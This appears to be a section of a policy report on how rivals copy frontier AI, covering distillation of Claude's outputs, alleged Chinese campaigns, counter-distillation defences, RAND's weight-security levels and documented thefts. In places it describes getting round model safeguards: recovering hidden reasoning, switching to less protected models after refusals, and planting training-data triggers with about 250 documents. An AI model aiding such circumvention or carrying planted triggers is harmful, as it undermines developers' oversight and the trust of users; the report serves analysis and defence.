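It is harder to judge how easily a rival could copy the know-how for training a new model. More of it is written down than in most engineering, because researchers put their methods into code and keep records of their experiments. Code also runs the same way for a thief as for its author, as long as the thief has similar hardware. But records rarely explain why a team abandoned one approach or how it rescued a failing training run, so a rival would learn more about those decisions by hiring someone who was there. Chinese laboratories are well placed to use whatever they get, because they do original research and are only months behind. The East German results suggest that stolen information is most useful to a follower that close. Copying the *Dreadnought* took years and copying Western jet engines took decades, so a gap of months suggests that AI models are relatively easy to copy.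 But we can't tell from the gap how much of China's progress comes from copying.

Stolen models go out of date much faster than stolen weapon designs. The bomb design that Fuchs handed over in 1945 still made a formidable weapon in 1949. A rival that relied on stolen models would have to keep stealing them. If it also neglected its own research, as East Germany seems to have done, it would fall behind as soon as the thefts stopped.

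Chip manufacturing is much closer to the jet engine. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps, which engineers adjust through long experience, and a rival cannot learn how to carry them out from the chip's design. East Germany spied heavily on Western electronics, and the 2017 version of Glitz and Meyersson's study estimates that without this espionage, West Germany's productivity lead in electronics in 1989 would have been 562% instead of 416%. But East Germany was still far behind. It spent heavily on developing a one-megabit memory chip and showed samples in 1988, but never mass-produced it.

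## Copying a model through its outputs

Distillation lets a rival copy much of what a model does from its answers, without access to its weights. During 2026, American companies and officials accused eight Chinese developers of doing this covertly, most of them on a huge scale.

### How distillation works

The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. The student's developer chooses a skill, such as repairing faulty code, and assembles thousands of problems that exercise it. It sends these to the teacher, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones, for example by running the code to see whether it works. It then trains the student to reproduce the rest. For each answer, the training software calculates a loss:

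loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, yₜ is one token (a word or piece of a word) of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigned to that token, given the problem and the tokens before it. A token assigned 10% adds 2.3 to the loss, and a token assigned 90% adds 0.1. The software adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total loss, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

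Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for copying a model through its outputs. In the stricter sense of the term, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gave to every possible next token. Companies selling access to models rarely reveal all of these probabilities.

The most valuable answers include the teacher's chain of thought, the step-by-step working it writes before its final answer. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, calls this reasoning the prize because it is the most expensive ability to build. American laboratories build it largely through reinforcement learning. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, they now spend more than half of their computing on such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Reinforcement learning involves many failed attempts,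 which a student model can skip by training on the working from a successful one.

A rival can also use the teacher in other parts of training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists writing new practice problems, removing errors from training data, and grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading is especially useful for long tasks where only a capable model can judge the result, such as converting a large program to another programming language.

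A company that sells answers can't wholly prevent rivals from copying its model, because any answer can be used as a training example. It can turn away distillers only if it recognises them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a request that Claude act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Many honest customers might send such a request, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations. A careful rival therefore spreads its requests around. Some customers also reach Claude through Amazon's cloud service, which promises not to share their requests or the answers with the model's developer.

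### The DeepSeek-R1 results

The clearest public results come from DeepSeek, which released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and used R1's answers to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compared their scores on AIME (a hard mathematics contest for school pupils), MATH (a broader set of contest problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
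|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are those a model uses for any one token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, far more than the active count in the table. The 32-billion-parameter student scored about nine-tenths as high as its teacher on AIME, and the smallest student scored just over a third as high. Even the smallest did well on the easier MATH problems, so the apparent success of distillation depends heavily on the test.

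DeepSeek reported in its R1 paper that it also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's answers. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled one. Distilling the small model also took less computing power.

It is harder to say what this means for a laboratory trying to copy Claude. DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning, which developers of closed models now hide. It was also training small student models. Chinese laboratories' best models are far larger, so size limits them less, but they need to learn much more than contest mathematics.

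### The alleged campaigns

In its February disclosure, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and the laboratories had allegedly used resellers to get access. Anthropic said technical records tied some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

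Four months later Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on a letter that counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave a higher figure of 151 million between May and July. The periods overlap, so the two figures should not be added. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day.

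| Company | Exchanges in the February disclosure | Exchanges in the September disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

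Companies don't always use exchanges as training examples. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. Some customers may therefore have judged Kimi by Claude's answers. Moonshot also saved at least some of those answers for training.

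Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion. The exchanges were divided very unequally among the three companies. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model, while Moonshot and MiniMax had used Claude much more broadly.

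In September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a stronger accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development. That inference is weak. Scale is good evidence that the companies found distillation worth paying for, but it doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from distillation.

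Some of the agencies' details are also doubtful. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek updated R1 and V3 after their first release, which could explain why later American models appear on the list, but not how DeepSeek could have used these two by mid-2025. The agencies also report that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 went on public sale on 9 June 2026 and was off the market for part of that month. K3 came out in July, so Moonshot could have used the data only late in K3's training.

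China denies the American accusation, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). Chinese critics also argue that distillation is nothing to be ashamed of. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a story in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian said that the whole industry uses distillation and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". In September, Anthropic alleged that SenseTime had also bought Claude's answers from data vendors and trained on them.

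The charge of double standards is harder to dismiss. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors who accused it of using pirated copies of their books. American laboratories trained their models on vast amounts of other people's writing without asking, and now object when others train on those models' outputs. The false identities are a real difference between the two cases, but Anthropic's use of pirated books makes it awkward for the company to press the point.

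Large-scale distillation very likely happened. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have reported similar campaigns, and Anthropic's accounts are specific enough that errors would embarrass the company. But almost all the public evidence comes from American companies that compete with those they accuse, and only the accusers can see the traffic.

### What copying is worth

The most useful estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), as described by ChinaTalk. IFP estimates that the 16-fold American advantage in compute should give a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months. It based the figure for distillation partly on DeepSeek's R1 experiments. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if those are worth 13 months, 6.5 months is two doublings. Distillation would therefore help Chinese laboratories about as much as having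 four times as many chips, and they would still be about 6.5 months behind.

This fits the observed average gap of about seven months almost too well. If distillation accounts for the whole difference between 13 months and 6.5, published research, rumours and China's own efficient methods contribute nothing. ChinaTalk suspects the total benefit of following is somewhat larger than 6.5 months. But it also adds two months to the gap to account for unreleased American models. That makes the gap nine months and leaves only four of the 13 for every kind of copying combined.

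The result depends heavily on the size of the compute advantage. A ten-to-one advantage implies an 11-month lead, so a seven-month gap would leave four months to attribute to copying. If the advantage were five to one, there would be almost nothing left to attribute. The calculation also assumes that compute is the only thing holding Chinese laboratories back.

Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. His estimate adds little independent support, since he also works with IFP and co-wrote its August policy report. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) urges the government to help companies counter distillation.

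In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI's Anson Ho considers how a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute might stay close. He compares innovating, replicating the leader's advances and distilling its models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer laboratory more than the richer one.

Ho doubts that innovation does, partly because testing ideas takes so much compute. Some of the best methods also save more compute as models get larger, and American laboratories can pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

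Replication can be fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing OpenAI used for o1.

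Even a laboratory that instantly understood a new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. Leaders also replicate the work of Chinese laboratories, whose papers they read and whose open-weight models they can inspect, so much of the benefit is mutual. Ho concludes that replication can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

Of the three, distillation favors followers most, because the leader has no better model to learn from. Ho guesses that it cuts the compute needed for broadly similar abilities by a factor of several, but less than ten. IFP's implied factor of four is consistent with this, but both estimates rely on the R1 experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Those experiments showed savings of several times on GPQA Diamond and more than a hundred times on MATH, so they don't support any single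 number.

Ho's other evidence is indirect. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from larger ones, are nearly as popular as the originals, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. But the small models often do much worse on tests of factual knowledge.

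Some specialists think even this overstates distillation's importance. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a frontier model's answers are an excellent starting point for teaching a model to reason, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. A student model still needs its own reinforcement learning to handle many kinds of task, as Lambert has also argued. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* takes a plausible middle position. Distillation may account for a small share of a Chinese model's total ability, but it shortens the last and most expensive part of getting from a strong base model to one near the frontier.

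A student model can match or surpass its teacher at some tasks, because it can learn from several teachers and then improve through its own practice. The White House claimed in an April 2026 memorandum that distilled models fall short of the originals and appear comparable only on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

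Distillation makes it easier to catch up with the leader than to overtake it across the board. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly reasoned that distillation merely replicates what Claude can already do, so ByteDance might keep closing the gap but would struggle to get ahead. Fear of the White House may also have motivated the ban.

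The estimate that distillation is worth about six months is therefore only a reasonable guess. A proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS still thinks distillation matters a great deal, because otherwise firms in such a competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake by doing it. That is good evidence that distillation is worthwhile, but firms would have reason to do it even if it gained them only two months.

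Resemblance between models is even weaker evidence of copying. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but a model could learn to do that from the many chatbot conversations on the public internet.

### What the defences can do

The main defence is to hide the teacher model's reasoning. Anthropic now shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning, and OpenAI also conceals the full text. Both companies have moved to close a loophole, found in August, that let Chinese companies recover the hidden text. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI's testers had recovered hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts, and that figure fell to under 1%. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99%.

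A 99% cut, applied evenly to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, would still leave 1.5 million. At the low end of Lambert's estimate, that is about 14 billion tokens, more than three times what it took to distil R1. The remaining text would be less useful without the full reasoning. Even so, researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

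Hiding a model's reasoning protects some skills better than others. If the answer to a mathematics problem is a single number, most of what a copier wants is in the hidden working. In programming, a model edits files and runs tests on the customer's machine, so the customer necessarily sees what it does. A rival can collect those actions, keep the ones that produce working code and train on them. Programming is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research, and the alleged campaigns concentrated on it.

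Detection means looking for the patterns that distillers leave across accounts. It has uncovered large campaigns, though often after the distillers had collected millions of answers. Honest customers vastly outnumber distillers, so any company that relies on detection has to deal with many false alarms. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90% of distillers but wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. Among 100,000 accounts, it would flag 90 distillers and 999 honest customers.

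How a developer responds to a flagged account matters because the customer may be honest. Anthropic can ask for proof of identity, which takes an honest customer a few minutes. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, which would make the copied data less useful. This defence is the most likely to do serious harm by mistake, because a wrongly flagged customer would get worse answers without knowing it, and a hospital or a bank might act on them.

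A large grey market undermines identity checks. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes resellers who sell people in China access to American models under false or borrowed identities, often at 70 to 90% below the official price. Students, professors and programmers pay for most of the same services that distillers use, and some resellers sell records of their customers' conversations as training data. A laboratory can therefore buy Claude's answers without using Claude itself. Uren expects the market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban.

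Rivals can also switch to a less protected model. Anthropic reports that Z.ai first tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. One laboratory's defences may just lead distillers to copy its competitors' models instead.

Restricting a model's release works best against distillation. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it never offered to the general public. But few laboratories can afford to give up sales to the public for long. Uren similarly argues that the export controls that briefly took Fable off the market would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only by stopping nearly everyone from using the model.

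The milder measures have drawbacks too. Hindustan Times reports that they may cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue. Anthropic now charges for requests that Claude refuses because they look like distillation, so an honest customer whose request is wrongly flagged pays without getting an answer. New accounts can no longer edit the earlier parts of a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning, which some developers did for legitimate reasons. Customers who see only a summary of that reasoning find it harder to check how Claude reached an answer.

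The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap between Chinese and leading models could grow from between three and six months to about nine. A wider gap could eventually help show how much distillation was worth. But it will be hard to separate the effect of these defences from that of chip restrictions, because the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time.

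### Whether it is theft

No US law specifically forbids training one model on another's answers. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described the campaigns as breaches of the companies' terms of service, which is a contractual violation. A contract is not much use against a company in China that signed up under someone else's name. Copyright is also a poor fit, because US law protects the work of human authors rather than the output of a model such as Claude.

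The way distillers get access is much harder to defend legally than the training. CNAS argues that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud and may break the federal law against unauthorised access to computers. Anthropic alleges that some resellers use stolen payment cards, which is plainly a crime. So "theft" is a fair word for some of what the resellers do, but misleading for the training itself. A letter from technology companies similarly distinguishes distillation from misappropriation.

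Osmonbekov (2026) reports that current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. The US Commerce Department does not treat access to a model over the internet as a controlled item, so even if it put a Chinese laboratory on its trade blacklist, American companies might still be free to let that laboratory query their models.

In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter these campaigns. Anthropic wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. CNAS would go further and have the president declare a national emergency, then ban American companies from serving named offenders. It also wants the government to confirm that laboratories may share warning signs with each other, because the laboratories worry that doing so could break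 competition and privacy laws.

The US government has been reluctant to use the powers it already has. Uren notes that in June the administration held off on blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid a dispute with Beijing.

Any new law would also have to define the offence. CNAS defines "adversarial distillation" as copying for the benefit of a foreign adversary, so a French or American company that did the same thing would not be guilty of it. This definition makes sense if the aim is to protect the American lead over China, but less sense if the wrong is taking a company's work without permission, which is how Anthropic defines illicit distillation.

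American companies also profit from the models they complain about. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer their cloud customers open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, although Google is one of the companies that reported distillation. Sequoia Capital points out that Western developers of open models have no lawful way to learn directly from American frontier models. But they can train on a Chinese open-weight model if its licence allows, and pick up whatever it learned from Claude.

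## Protecting model weights and research secrets from a state

Distillation gives a rival only a model's answers, so a state that wants the model itself can try to steal the weights. No leading laboratory can now count on stopping a capable state that makes a serious effort. Weights could become much harder to steal by the end of the decade if laboratories accept slower research. The ideas behind the models will stay harder to protect, because staff need to know them to do their jobs and will remember them outside work.

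### RAND's scale

Most people in this debate use the vocabulary of *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and the laboratories. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing login details, breaking the system that controls access, and getting round it, for example through a forgotten copy of the file. The other five are attacks specific to AI (including distillation), tapping networks and equipment, physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers, and recruiting or coercing staff. Strong defences in one category don't make up for weak defences in another, because a thief needs only one way in.

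RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by what they could spend on a single operation, and defined a security level for each class. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security |
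| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but better access | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
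| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | No connection to outside networks, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

The most capable states can run SL4-level operations more than 100 times a year. Each costs up to $10 million, a small fraction of the hundreds of millions needed to build a leading model. A state can therefore attempt AI theft without making it a top priority.

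When RAND (2024) announced the study, it gave the example of finding and exploiting a flaw in a target's machine-learning software. Experts estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of success, and the most capable state more than 80%. These are not the odds of stealing Claude, because they cover one step of a theft from an average technology company with only basic security.

Adding layers of defence can sharply reduce the odds of theft. If, for illustration, an attacker had an independent 50% chance of getting through each layer, one attempt in four would succeed against two layers, one in 16 against four, and one in 256 against eight. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be above 99% with two layers, about 72% with four, and below 8% with eight. Real layers are less independent, since one corrupt administrator may be able to open several.

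AI could weaken layered defences further. Lohn (2026), who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, warned in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to the USCC, that an AI attacker can keep probing every layer and find the holes. In April, Lohn considered AI's wider boost to Chinese hacking more hypothetical than real. Defenders can use the same tools. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei considered that number representative of what AI was uncovering across the industry.

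RAND's experts largely agreed on the two lowest security levels but disagreed deeply about the two highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unworkable. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

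### The SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has been trying since March 2025 to work out how a laboratory could reach that level. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its draft standard of March 2026. The group wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

Under the draft, a laboratory would develop, train and internally use its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would be stored in enclaves within that network, each in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave. Secure rooms would normally have no windows, and wireless devices would be banned from them. Shielding would block the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a spy outside could otherwise pick up. Two authorised people would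 have to be present at all times.

Such a network can't serve customers over the internet. A laboratory could still keep its best model inside and sell a weaker one from ordinary data centres. This would protect the model that matters most for automating research, but it would also delay the income from it.

Parts of the design depend on technology that does not exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the surrounding computer or has physical access to the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for some of this protection. New security features take years to develop, so the draft concentrates on work that laboratories would have to start now.

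Even an isolated network needs training data from outside, and that data may contain hidden attacks. Thiergart and colleagues would screen it in a separate area, but they admit that the best screening methods would not stop a sophisticated attacker. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough without government help. Government vetting has limits too. Klaus Fuchs passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos, one of the most closely guarded laboratories of its time.

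### Where the laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at SL3. Anthropic, which had little reason to admit a weakness that wasn't real, had also conceded in its August risk report that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the level required.

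Progress seems to have been slow. In a May talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. This was an informal guess, and each level covers a wide range, so the laboratories may have improved more than the two ratings suggest. For example, NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that Anthropic has built an in-house security team and sweeps its offices for hidden devices.

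Still, SL3 is within reach. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks it down into 262 controls that a company can put in place within six to 12 months. The laboratories have had RAND's original plan since 2024, so they have little excuse for still falling short of a level meant to stop criminals and insiders. SL4 and SL5, however, require new buildings, new hardware and probably the state's help.

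OpenAI told the Financial Times that model security was one of its main priorities, and Anthropic called for government and industry to work together, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

The size of a model's weights helps to protect them. A data-centre connection of ten gigabits a second could send out a model the size of Kimi K3, about 2.8 terabytes, in 37 minutes. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, the same theft would take 32 days, giving defenders time to notice it. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits because some thought they would also hinder legitimate work.

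Laboratories can also keep weights in only a few places. Most people who use a model never need to read its weights, so a laboratory can give them software that returns answers without exposing the file. A model's architecture, the plan of its layers and connections, is much harder to confine because it is small enough for an engineer to memorise and many more people need to know it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to research secrets with the help of 20 experts. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory whose methods were two years behind the leader's would need about eight times as much compute to get the same result. Stolen ideas can therefore partly make up for a shortage of chips.

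The researchers found 44 ways to steal insights. Six are new, including drawing an employee out in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and getting information from former staff. These six would be little use for copying terabytes of weights, but a valuable idea may take only a few sentences to explain. The experts thought that even the attention mechanism central to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could have leaked through a conversation at a party. They also judged several routes feasible for amateurs, because those routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

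The two lowest insight levels mostly require basic precautions, such as encrypting laptops, properly closing the accounts of departing staff and sharing sensitive results only with the teams that need them. At level 3, a laboratory divides its research into formal compartments with code names, bans personal devices and monitors staff for unusual behaviour. Level 4 adds soundproof and radio-shielded rooms, strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report personal relationships, and a ban on AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. At level 5, remote work is banned, some staff may live on site, and nobody is allowed to work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

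Dividing research into compartments limits what one spy can take, but it doesn't stop a laboratory from hiring a spy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that a laboratory could ever isolate its insights completely, even at the highest level.

AI agents may make this problem worse by leading companies to put tacit knowledge into files. Lohn gives the example of the machine that prints the circuits of the most advanced chips. Keeping it running takes decades of engineers' experience. Companies are now writing down this kind of experience so that AI agents can use it, and a hacker can copy the files.

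The same is probably happening inside AI laboratories. An agent that runs experiments can leave a log of everything it tried and why, including the failures that researchers' own records rarely explain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access may reveal one compartment's secrets to staff in another. Automation could eventually help defenders too, if it means fewer people need to know each secret.

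### Known thefts and leaks

One Google software engineer, Linwei Ding, carried out the best-documented theft of AI secrets. Ding copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account over about a year from May 2022, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models. During that time, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. In 2023 Ding founded a company in China and circulated a document proposing to replicate and upgrade Google's system. Prosecutors said that an intern used Ding's Google identity card to make it look as though Ding was in the office.

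In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not prove that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government when he took the files. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing less than two weeks later, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort".

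Ding got one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* adds that the State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network and that Ding is appealing.

Ding, a Google employee with no proven backing from a spy agency, took files from the company for a year despite its strong reputation for security. The court found no proof that he was knowingly helping a state, so the case is not evidence of what a state can do. It is more worrying for that reason, because a trained agent would probably do better.

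Companies also fight over departing staff. In 2025 xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking secrets about Grok to a job at OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI, which denied the accusations. California, where most of the laboratories are, bans nearly all contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, so companies there rely heavily on trade-secret law, under which courts can order people to return files but can't make them forget ideas.

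Weights have leaked too. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which a model that was among the best of its time leaked permanently. The models were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, so neither leak required a break-in.

The evidence of successful attacks by states is thinner. TIME's *Exclusive Report* said that staff at Gladstone AI, a consultancy, had heard of an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. Gladstone named neither the company nor the attackers. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* pointed out that the Financial Times offered no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. This is only mildly reassuring, because RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and the national security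 experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### How hard China would try

Lohn thinks China's motives for stealing American AI are mixed. Like Chan, Lohn thinks China cares less about having the most capable systems than about spreading cheap ones that are good enough. China also blocks American AI services. Its officials may fear relying on technology that Washington could cut off in a crisis, or that might contain hidden triggers. Researchers have found that 250 documents in the training data can be enough to plant such a trigger. Still, China is acquiring expertise, hardware and models by other means, including distillation and programmes to recruit scientists from abroad.

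China's reasons to steal the models themselves are getting stronger. The best models are now useful for hacking. Lohn argued that because Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public, China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. The laboratories also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which a spy agency might value as much as the model. Since Lohn testified, US officials have revealed that Anthropic and OpenAI developed software that can break certain kinds of encryption, according to Free Press Journal. Such software would interest any intelligence service, whatever its government thinks about the AI race.

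### What a thief would still lack

A thief who has a model's weights needs only chips and its architecture to run the model, and RAND thinks it might be possible to work out the architecture from the weights. The thief could remove the model's safeguards, would avoid the developer's monitoring, and would see the full reasoning that American companies now hide from distillers.

Running a few copies is cheap, so a spy agency could do a lot of damage with a stolen model. China's shortage of chips would make it much harder to run enough copies for a whole economy. A government that wanted to keep the theft secret also could not offer the model openly to its companies.

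A thief who took only the weights would also lack the methods for training a successor. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that stolen weights give immediate use of one model, while a stolen training method can improve every model its new owner builds. But the method is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. China has all three, though it is short of chips.

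*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that stealing model weights could wipe out years of technological advantage. For China this is an exaggeration, because most estimates put Chinese models less than a year behind, and a theft can't erase more than the existing lead. It could still erase that lead overnight, including the part that comes from models the laboratories have not released.

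As models take over more of the work of AI research, these limits on the thief will weaken. A stolen model that could do a good researcher's job would help design its own successor. The thief would then mainly lack compute for experiments. The thief would also have to check the model for traps, much as Soviet physicists checked the papers that Fuchs gave them.

### What strong security costs

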